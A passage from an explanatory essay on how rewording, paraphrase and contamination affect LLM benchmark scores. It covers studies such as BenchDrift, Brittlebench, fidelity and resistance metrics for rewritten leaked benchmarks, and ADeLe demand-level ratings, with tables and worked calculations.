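Thakur and colleagues illustrate the method with a GSM8K problem about four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick and the second is 50 mm. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so their total thickness is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved the original. It also solved a version set in an artist's studio, a politely worded version, and one that calls the second book "the next book" and the third "the following book". It failed a version that splits the problem into sub-questions, replying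 that it did not have enough information.

Phi-4 may have been right, because in the abridged text that Thakur and colleagues print, the statement that the third book is 5 mm thinner has become a question about how much thinner it is. Unless the omitted part gives the thicknesses, nobody could calculate the total, and the validator should have rejected this version.

In another, more convincing BenchDrift example, John buys four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each, for a total of $22. Qwen3-8B solved this problem but failed when the seller became a grower at a farmers' market and John became a customer. The rewording kept all the facts and the same arithmetic.

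### Worst-case and best-case scores

Thakur and colleagues took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MATH-Hard (difficult mathematics problems). They report three scores for each model. The usual score is the share of original problems that the model solves. The worst-case score counts a problem only if the model solves the original and every new version. The best-case score counts it if the model solves at least one of them. The table gives the usual score, with the worst and best cases in brackets:

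| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% (38.0–99.0) | 81.2% (23.4–97.0) | 61.8% (16.2–93.6) |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% (38.2–99.2) | 80.6% (21.4–95.6) | 58.8% (15.2–83.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% (27.6–98.2) | 68.0% (15.2–94.8) | 49.4% (7.8–82.4) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% (15.2–98.2) | 64.4% (13.6–95.0) | 43.8% (3.4–85.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% (18.8–97.4) | 62.2% (16.4–92.6) | 26.0% (0.8–69.6) |
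| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% (4.4–88.8) | 72.0% (21.0–95.4) | 38.0% (2.4–75.8) |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% (1.4–88.6) | 46.4% (5.8–89.6) | 19.4% (0.0–66.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% (2.8–91.2) | 54.8% (14.2–92.4) | 9.0% (0.0–46.6) |

The average gap between worst and best case is 74.7 points. A worst-case score over many versions is low almost by construction, since adding versions can only lower it. A model that independently succeeds on each version 95% of the time gets all of 13 versions right 51% of the time and all of 20 only 36% of the time. Phi-4's fall from 93.4% to 38.2% therefore can't be attributed to rewording alone.

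The number of versions therefore matters, and Thakur and colleagues give two figures for it. Their experimental setup gives an average of 20.2 per problem, ranging from 3 to 92, but their discussion of how many versions an evaluator needs gives roughly 13. The share of problems on which a model's answer changed also differs, at 74.7% in the main results and 67.2% in the later analysis, so the later analysis may have used a smaller set.

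If a model had an independent 93.4% chance of solving the original problem and each of 13 versions, its expected worst-case score would be 0.934¹⁴, or 38.4%, which is almost exactly Phi-4's result. With 20 versions and the original, it would be 24%.

Rewording may still have harmed Phi-4, because a model's errors are usually not independent. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under 24 conditions, including paraphrases, stray characters and different sampling settings. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they gave the same answer under all 24 conditions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. Independent errors would have produced only 33% to 54%. If Phi-4's errors normally cluster on certain problems in the same way, its worst case should have been well above 38%, so the rewordings probably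 caused some wrong answers. The average score over all versions would show how many, but Thakur and colleagues do not report it.

The best case has the opposite bias. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. All eight models had best-case scores of about 90% to 97% on MMLU, but these scores are weak evidence of knowledge.

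Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because strong models lost more answers than they gained while weak ones often gained more. Much of this difference arises because a model that scores 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points but can lose 94.8. As a share of the answers that were originally right, weaker models lost more. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B got at least one new version wrong for 60% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 94% for Mistral-7B. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues likewise found that models were more consistent on tasks they did well.

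### Which rewordings do most harm

The results for individual rewordings are more useful to a test maker because they do not depend on a worst case. Thakur and colleagues calculated how often each of 32 rewordings turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rate ranged from 11.7% for adding whitespace to 48.9% for splitting a problem into sub-questions, and was 27.9% for telling the problem as a story.

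These break rates still overstate the change in difficulty because they leave out answers that went from wrong to right. Recasting a problem as a program made 41.2% of right answers wrong but also corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. The average score on the original problems, across all models and benchmarks, was 59%. Applying both rates to that average gives about 44%, a fall of about 15 points. That is roughly 0.6 logits, a large change in difficulty but much smaller than the break rate alone suggests. The estimate is rough because not every problem received this rewording.

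Some answers would change after almost any edit. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero so that repeated runs should give the same answer. But a model that solves a problem on 70% of attempts at a normal temperature gives only one answer at zero, and a trivial edit may change it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a low temperature a fragile remedy. He found that variation between a model's answers to the same question often adds more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions does.

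Adding whitespace gives a rough baseline for this instability, because most readers would hardly notice the change. It broke 11.7% of answers, probably more because the model is unstable than because the new text is harder. Splitting a problem into sub-questions broke four times as many, so instability alone probably doesn't explain that result.

A faulty version could explain it, as the bookshelf example suggests. The list of rewordings also includes removing content and adding ambiguity, which could easily change the task. The validator should catch such cases, but no person checked its decisions or those of the judge. Most of the supposedly irrelevant clauses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* failed a similar check, so a model asked to preserve the task may not do so.

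Thakur and colleagues tested whether the results depended on which models wrote, checked and marked the versions. In three other arrangements, the share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, while the order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed. That drop of about 10 to 12 points is larger than the margins of error for individual results, which are at most 4.4 points, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as within them. So the ranking of models seems dependable, but the size of the effect depends considerably on the models used in the three supporting roles. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that models that agree with one another may still share a blind spot.

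Larger edits made more right answers wrong. The share was 19.6% for versions of about the original length, 28.9% for shorter ones and 34.7% for those more than twice as long. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is not just due to problems becoming easier. The same pattern would also appear if larger edits more often removed a needed fact or gave the solver more to keep track of.

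### A harder item or a brittle model

A model that fails a reworded problem may be brittle, meaning unusually sensitive to wording that should not matter, or the new version may be harder. Wording can matter a great deal to people too, as it did in Hudson's experiment with birds and worms.

The two explanations fit into the Rasch formula as separate terms:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b − d − s

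Here b is the difficulty of the original, d is the difficulty the new version adds for every test taker, and s is an extra penalty for one model. Suppose two models each have a 73% chance of solving the original. If d = 0.5 and s = 0 for both, each model's chance falls to 62%. If d = 0 and only the second model has a penalty, of s = 1, the first stays at 73% and the second falls to 50%. The average is about 62% in both cases, so a test maker who saw only the average could not tell whether the new version was harder for everyone or only for one model.

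Agreement between models helps to separate them. Thakur and colleagues ranked the rewordings by break rate for each model, then compared the rankings for every pair of models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.77, and they conclude that fragility is a property of the rewording rather than the model. In the terms above, d accounts for much of the difference between rewordings, so "split into sub-questions" looks like a radical that a difficulty description should include.

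There are other reasons why the models might agree, though. If a version omits a necessary fact, every model will fail it. Some rewordings also apply only to long problems, whose answers may be more fragile to begin with, and every model received the same problems. And all eight test takers were language models, which learn from similar text and could share a weakness that people do not have. Giving the same versions to people would help to tell these cases apart:

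| Who solves the original but fails the new version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People and most models | The version is harder, or its text is faulty |
| Most models but few people | Language models share a weakness |
| One model, on many problems | That model is brittle |
| Different models on different problems | Mostly chance |

Psychometricians have a standard framework for comparing groups, called differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes it as testing whether an item has the same difficulty for groups of equal ability. A reworded item would show differential functioning if it gave trouble to models but not to people who had done equally well on the original items. Establishing equal ability is the hard part, especially if some models have memorized the original wording from their training data.

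Agreement between models about kinds of rewording also doesn't extend to single paraphrases. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each everyday request in a set and had people check the meaning. Seven models agreed only weakly on which paraphrases gave the worst results, with a Kendall's W of 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven models, that is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.11.

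This is compatible with the 0.77 for BenchDrift. Each break rate averages over many problems, which largely cancels out chance differences, but the score for a single paraphrase still includes them. The tasks also differed, since Cao and colleagues had another model compare open-ended responses. A general rule such as "avoid sub-questions" may therefore be useful to a test maker, but it is much harder to predict which of two ordinary paraphrases a given model will do worse on.

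Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, try to separate difficulty from brittleness within a single model. They record whether the model is right (1) or wrong (0) on each version of each item, and split the variance of these results in two. If p is the share of an item's versions that the model gets right, the two parts are:

- the item part, which is the variance of p between items
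- the prompt part, which is the average of p(1 − p) over items

For example, a model might solve all four versions of one item and two of the four versions of another. Then p is 1 for the first item and 0.5 for the second, the item part is 0.0625, and the prompt part is (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.125. The prompt part is two-thirds of the total, a share that Romanou and colleagues call the model's brittleness. Brittleness was around half for most of the open-weight models they tested and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

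But this share would be the same if two versions of the second item were harder for everyone. The calculation counts any difference between versions as brittleness, so it cannot separate d from s. The share also includes random variation between runs, because each model answered each version only once. Romanou and colleagues therefore call it an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

They had three experts check samples of the edits most likely to alter meaning, such as typos and deleted words, and had a model check a larger sample. The new version kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of cases. A changed task is therefore a less likely explanation here than in BenchDrift, though a question full of typos may also be harder for people to read.

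### Scores fall, but rankings often survive

Ordinary paraphrases have much smaller effects than BenchDrift's worst cases. In *Brittlebench*, even the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered scores by about a point or less for most models, although GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7 points. Typos and similar changes to words lowered scores by 6 to 9 points.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues ran the largest of the 2025 studies, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 did worse, 5 did about the same and 1 improved. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings (the original and five paraphrases) for 15% to 30% of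 questions.

The rankings of models nevertheless changed little. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. The wide range of the models' average scores, from 24% to 87%, made this easier to achieve, since a change of a few points could not reorder most pairs. Romanou and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting any change in the ranking, on a narrower group of six open-weight models. A single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

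Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, examined two models on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. Each model answered paraphrases that the other had written:

| Model | ARC-Easy, original | ARC-Easy, paraphrased | ARC-Challenge, original | ARC-Challenge, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 84% | 89% | 83% |
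| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 74% | 75% | 69% |

Qwen stayed ahead on both parts, but with only two models, this is weak evidence that rankings are stable. The models saw different paraphrases, so Mistral's larger drop on ARC-Easy could also reflect poorer rewriting by Qwen. Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases added or left out information. He suggests that memorised wording may explain part of the drops, but he did not test for contamination. If so, it would matter to anyone who paraphrases leaked items to replace them. Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked their paraphrases by hand.

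A stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. In *perturber* (2026), one type of edit left every model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge almost unchanged, although about fifty of each model's answers changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when the instructions around the questions were reworded. Seven models had steady average scores across 12 sets of instructions when a language model marked the answers for meaning. Under stricter automatic scoring, one model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had ranged from 25% to 90%. Yet when people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions received the same mark under all 12 sets. The model got the other 27% right under some instructions and wrong under others, which would lower a worst-case score even though the average barely moved.

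As in the GRE trial, stable rankings do not show that difficulty has stayed the same, because all the scores may have fallen together. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found nearly this pattern when they replaced words in MMLU with synonyms. The 23 models' scores fell by 7.7 points on average, but the rankings before and after had a tau of 0.98. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered scores by only 1.6 points.

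One of their questions asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option was "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, which the substitution changed to "Ladder of necessities". The answer key is still correct, but a student who had learned the name would now have to recognise the idea from an unfamiliar phrase. Larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU, perhaps because they had learned more of the original terms.

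## Rewriting leaked benchmarks: twenty strategies compared

A replacement for a leaked question must be different enough that a model gains nothing from having memorised the original, but similar enough to test the same thing at the same difficulty. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured how well 20 ways of updating a benchmark meet these two requirements, and found none that did well on both. They compared results question by question, so they could detect changes even when the average score stayed stable.

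### Training clean models on the test

To measure the effect of a leak, an evaluator needs the same model before and after the leak. Sun and colleagues created such pairs themselves. They first checked 14 open-weight models for signs that the benchmarks were already in their training data. In one check, they hid a wrong answer option and asked the model to supply it, which should be nearly impossible for a model that was not trained on the question. They dropped the four models that failed a check and kept the other ten, which have 3 to 34 billion parameters.

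Such checks can miss contamination. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a survey in which some detection methods did no better than guessing on text from a model's original training. If a supposedly clean model had seen the questions, a drop in its score after rewording would again be ambiguous. This is not a concern for RepliQA, one of the five benchmarks, which asks about invented people and places and came out only in December 2024. The other four were GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

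The researchers then trained each model on each benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general examples and trained the model once on the mixture, to imitate an accidental leak. For intensive contamination, they trained the model three times on the benchmark alone, as a developer might to cheat. Mild contamination raised accuracy by an average of 5 points on ARC-Challenge and 18 points on TruthfulQA.

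### Matching results question by question

Some earlier researchers had judged updates by average scores. They considered an update successful if a contaminated model scored about the same on the new version as the clean model had on the original. Sun and colleagues object that two equal scores can come from different questions. They record a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one in three situations:

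- x is the clean model's result on an original question
- y is the clean model's result on the updated question
- z is the contaminated model's result on the updated question

Fidelity is the share of questions on which x and y agree, and contamination resistance is the share on which y and z agree. For n questions, the formulas are:

Fidelity = 1 − (1/n) Σ |x_i − y_i|

Resistance = 1 − (1/n) Σ |y_i − z_i|

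Here is an example with five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original (x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, updated (y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, updated (z) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |

All three scores are 40%, so the averages give no sign of a problem. But the clean model's result stayed the same only on Q3, so fidelity is 1/5, or 0.2. Contamination changed the results on Q1 and Q4, so resistance is 3/5, or 0.6.

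An evaluator needs to measure both fidelity and resistance because a high score on either one alone is easy to get. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1 by definition. Replacing a mathematics benchmark with history questions would probably give high resistance, but the new questions would no longer test mathematics.

Fidelity also limits how far the average score can have moved. If 6.5% of a model's results changed, its score can't have changed by more than 6.5 percentage points. It will have changed by less if some results went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Fidelity counts both kinds of change together, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the questions became harder or easier.

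### Small edits, large edits and new questions

Sixteen of the strategies were supposed to preserve a question's meaning. Eleven made a single kind of edit, and five combined several. The other four used a language model to write a new question based on the old one. These are some of the results for 1,000 MMLU questions, averaged over the ten models:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
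|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Add a meaningless web link | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Reorder the answer options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| ITD (four edits) | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA (six edits) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
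| New question on applying the concept | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| New question on analysing relationships | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| New question on recalling basic ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on the clean models but gave almost no protection against contamination. Mild contamination changed 11.8% of results on the original questions and 11.2% on the reworded ones.

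ITD adds background to the question, rearranges its sentences, substitutes synonyms and rewords the answer options. MPA does all of this, adds a wrong option and shuffles the options. MPA changed almost a third of the clean models' results, yet contamination still changed 9.9% of results on the MPA version. The extra option can also affect difficulty directly, since it lowers the chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question from 25% to 20%.

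ITD gave nearly the same resistance as MPA but much higher fidelity. Translation into Chinese lowered fidelity considerably without improving resistance. Larger changes to the questions therefore don't necessarily give better protection.

Newly written questions had the highest resistance. Sun and colleagues tried them on only one other benchmark, ARC-Challenge, where the questions' fidelity ranged from 0.728 to 0.766 and their resistance under mild contamination ranged from 0.951 to 0.979.

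None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies significantly improved resistance over the unchanged version on all five benchmarks. This is a strict standard, especially as mild contamination had given the models only a small advantage on ARC-Challenge. But the gains were also modest on TruthfulQA, where the advantage was much larger. There, MPA reduced the share of results changed by mild contamination from 20.6% to 16.6%.

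RepliQA is only an apparent exception. Translation into Chinese scored about 0.96 on both fidelity and resistance there. It did improve resistance, which was only 0.709 for the unchanged benchmark, but the high fidelity means little because the clean models apparently failed almost every question. Intensive contamination raised one model's accuracy by 92.9 points, so that model must have started below 8%. A model that fails almost every question in both English and Chinese will have high fidelity even if the translation is much harder.

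### A chemistry question and a voting question

One ARC-Challenge question asks for the products when hydrochloric acid reacts with sodium hydroxide. A student has to know or work out that the reaction gives sodium chloride and water. The strategy that writes questions on analysing relationships changed the question to ask how these products compare with those of other acid-base reactions, so the student now needs to know about a whole class of reactions.

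Sun and colleagues say that this greatly increased the question's complexity. The reasoning probably is more complex, but difficulty also depends on the answer options. If only one option states that such reactions generally produce a salt and water, some students may find the new question easy. The researchers would have to calibrate both versions to find out whether the difficulty changed.

The second example is a TruthfulQA question about the age at which you can vote. The listed answer is that it depends on the country. MPA added some background about democracy in the United States and changed the question to the minimum voting age there. The correct answer is now 18, so a model that gives it is marked wrong. Sun and colleagues point out that low fidelity can mean either that the question tests something different or that the answer key no longer fits. They recommend that people check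 questions from low-fidelity strategies, but this checking removes much of the saving from automation.

*RePro* (2026) automates part of this check for mathematics. Its rewriting program keeps a new problem only if it can express the problem formally and a proof program can verify the answer. All the problems it kept from MATH and GSM8K were well defined and had correct answers. This prevents errors like the one in the voting question but does not keep difficulty the same. The proof program may reject valid problems that it cannot solve. If these tend to be harder, the new benchmark will be easier than the old one.

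### Equally hard questions can have low fidelity

Chance alone can produce a fidelity as low as 0.686, so the figure is not evidence that nearly a third of the questions changed in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving the original question and an 80% chance of solving the new one, and the two results are independent. It gets both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so its results agree only 68% of the time.

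More generally, if p and q are the chances of success on the two versions, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The table gives some values, with changes in difficulty calculated from the Rasch formula:

| Original, p | Updated, q | Change in difficulty | Expected fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | None | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | None | 91% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.7 logits harder | 86% |
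| 99% | 97% | 1.1 logits harder | 96% |

Questions that have become more than a logit harder can have a fidelity of 96% for a very strong model, while equally hard questions have 68% for a somewhat weaker one. An evaluator therefore can't interpret a fidelity score without knowing how often the models answer correctly. If they answered 78% of both the old and the new questions correctly, even unrelated new questions would have a fidelity of about 66%, close to that of the newly written MMLU questions.

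Independence is a pessimistic assumption for a light rewording, since a model that knows a fact will usually get both versions right. Sun and colleagues also removed some chance variation by taking the model's most probable option as its answer to each multiple-choice question. But trivial changes still had an effect, as the whitespace edits did in BenchDrift. Adding a meaningless web link changed 5.2% of the MMLU results, so the same instability may explain most of the 6.5% for synonyms. Reordering the answer options changed 18.6%, although the questions still required the same knowledge.

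Sun and colleagues acknowledge that low fidelity doesn't prove that a new benchmark is bad. They want each new question to test the same thing as its original, which is a stricter requirement than equal difficulty. If a question is replaced with an equally difficult one on another topic, a model that is good at only one of the topics will get a different result. Fidelity can detect this kind of replacement, but comparing difficulty would miss it.

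Resistance also reflects changes unrelated to memorisation. On the unchanged GSM8K, mild contamination altered 25.2% of results but raised accuracy by only 11.5 points on average, so about 18% of results must have gone from wrong to right and about 7% from right to wrong. Memorising an answer shouldn't make a model get the question wrong, so those losses probably came from other effects of retraining. Training a comparison model on the 20,000 general examples alone would help show how many of the changes came from the leak.

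High resistance can also occur because the new questions are too easy. If a clean model already gets almost all of them right, contamination can change few results. This could explain some of the resistance of the newly written questions. Their low fidelity neither confirms nor rules this out, because it could result from questions becoming either easier or harder.

### What repeated trials and more models would add

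One way to reduce the effect of chance variation is to have a model answer each question many times and compare its success rates. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran the same clean version of Meta's language model Llama-2 twice on unchanged GSM8K questions. With one sampled answer per question, the two runs disagreed on 19% of questions, which is a fidelity of only 0.81 by the definition above. With 50 sampled answers per question in each run, the success rates differed by only 4.1 percentage points on average.

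With 50 attempts at each version of a question, the difference between two success rates near 80% has a standard error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 80% to 50% on one question, but not a drop to 75%.

Hou and colleagues also found the pattern from the five-question example on a larger scale. They tested methods that suppress memorised answers by changing how a contaminated model generates text, without changing the questions. One method brought the average success rate to within about 2 points of the clean model's. But the rates on individual questions were still off by 19 points on average, because the method suppressed some answers too much and others too little.

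Repeated trials with one model can show that its chance of success has changed, but the new question might not be any harder for other models. To estimate a change in difficulty for models in general, the evaluator must test many models and place both versions of the question on a common scale. With only ten models, the standard error of the difference between two difficulties is at least 0.9 logits, which is too large to judge whether a single question's difficulty has changed.

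Ten models can still be enough to estimate a strategy's average effect, because the evaluator can combine results from hundreds of questions. Reporting how many answers went from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right, would be a useful start. If synonym replacement changed 5% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, fidelity would be 0.935 and the score would fall by 3.5 points. If 3.25% changed in each direction, fidelity would still be 0.935, but the score would stay the same.

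### Why leaked answers survive rewording

No later study appears to report a rewriting method that clearly does better on both fidelity and resistance. An experiment by Opoku and Banahene suggests why. They trained four small models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions, with four random seeds per model, and tested them on paraphrases that kept the numbers and the answer. They compared the results with those for 100 questions they had not leaked, to remove changes that affect all questions alike.

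The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on the paraphrases, which the models had never seen. About three-quarters of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%) therefore remained after rewording, so the models had evidently learned more than the exact words of the questions. The share may be different for large models trained on a benchmark by accident, because these models had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the researchers deliberately concentrated the leak.

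In multiple-choice questions, a model can also recognise a memorised answer among the options, even after the question is reworded. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene leaked ARC questions to one small model, each with the text of its correct option. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 points when they reworded the question but kept the options. When they reworded the options too, the gain was still 24 points, about half the original advantage.

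Synonym replacement left the answer options intact, which helps explain why it did so little in the study by Sun and colleagues. They found that rewording only the options raised resistance on ARC-Challenge from 0.870 to 0.904 under intensive contamination but made no difference under mild contamination. To remove more of the advantage from contamination, a test maker probably has to change the numbers, the facts or the task itself. Such changes are more likely to alter difficulty, as they did for some models in *GSM-Symbolic*.

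Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing only the internal numbers that a model computes while reading each question, instead of rewriting the text. A model could continue from those numbers and answer, but developers could not use them for ordinary training. Every model represents text differently, so the evaluator would have to translate the numbers for each new model, and an imperfect translation could make a question harder. The proposal is only useful for new benchmarks, because it cannot remove what models have already learned from leaked ones.

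## Rating each item on scales of what it demands: ADeLe

The rewriting strategies that Sun and colleagues compared change a leaked question without recording what made it hard. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") records this by rating every item, whatever its subject, on the same 18 scales, each for one thing that an item can demand of whoever answers it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks this way in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

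ADeLe was built to explain why AI models succeed or fail and to predict how they will do on new tasks. A test maker might also use the ratings to describe an item's difficulty, much like the rows of features in the linear logistic test model, but that use needs different evidence.

### The scales and their levels

Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without demanding more ability. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options.

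On the knowledge scales, the levels roughly follow stages of schooling. These are the levels for natural sciences:

| Level | Name | Knowledge needed | People who could answer, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No natural science | Not applicable |
| 1 | Very low | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Low | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | Intermediate | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | High | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
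| 5+ | Very high | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

Zhou and colleagues based the last column on education statistics and how people specialise as they advance. They then used the same tenfold steps as a rule of thumb for the other scales, so that a 3 for logic would be comparable with a 3 for chemistry.

An item's ratings on all 18 scales make up its demand profile. A version of the study with the same title appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and in its supplement Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give this profile for a question about a 58-year-old man, evidently a medical one:

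| Scale | What it rates | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in the material | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Monitoring several lines of thought | 2 |
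| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Reasoning about objects in space | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and so on | 5 |
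| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic and computing | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and so on | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of history, psychology, art and so on | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere | 3 |
| Volume | Time a competent person needs, on a logarithmic scale | 2 |

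### How GPT-4o assigns the ratings

Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings, too many to do by hand at a reasonable cost, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the items, one scale at a time. The prompt contains a rubric that describes the scale and each of its levels, with three example items per level. GPT-4o reads the item, reasons step by step and gives a whole-number rating from 0 to 5.

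To check them, five of the study's authors rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which for six levels is

r_WG = 1 − s² / 2.92

where s² is the variance of the ratings that one item received, and 2.92 is the variance to expect if raters chose levels at random. Researchers usually regard a value above 0.7 as good. The people averaged 0.83 among themselves before any discussion. GPT-4o and the agreed human ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied sciences and a high of 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression.

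GPT-4o therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But if GPT-4o had been exactly one level off on every item, s² would be 0.5 and the index would still be 0.83. Some ratings differed by much more than one level. For a question about the results of fertilisation, people rated the demand for applied sciences 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4, perhaps because it counted the biology as medicine.

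Repeated ratings of the same item also vary. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the old and new ratings had an average index of 0.92. They call this near-perfect agreement, but the index would be about the same if half the ratings moved by one level and the rest didn't change. A test maker who rates an old item and its replacement once each could easily find that several of the 18 levels differ even when the demands are the same. Averaging several ratings of each item should reduce this problem.

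The choice of rater matters less than one might expect. DeepSeek-V3 had an average agreement index of 0.83 with the consensus human ratings, and even the small Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74.

### Predicting which items a model will solve

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the whole battery and measured each model's ability on every scale. To find a model's ability in natural sciences, they take its success rate on items at each level of that scale, leaving out items with a higher level on any other scale. The medical question, for example, doesn't count towards natural sciences, because its level for applied sciences is higher. They then fit a falling curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural sciences is 4.3.

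This ability figure depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. The model solved 62% of the items used for this curve. If the battery contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, its average score would fall below 40%, but neither its success rate at each level nor its ability would change.

To predict results on single items, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model, a random forest, for each language model. It estimates the language model's chance of success from the item's 18 levels and its unguessability. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text, one based on averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and the other a fine-tuned Llama model. The 2026 supplement adds simpler baselines, including GPT-4o's rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

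The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen item that the model solved above one that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Predictor uses | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
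| Question text, word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

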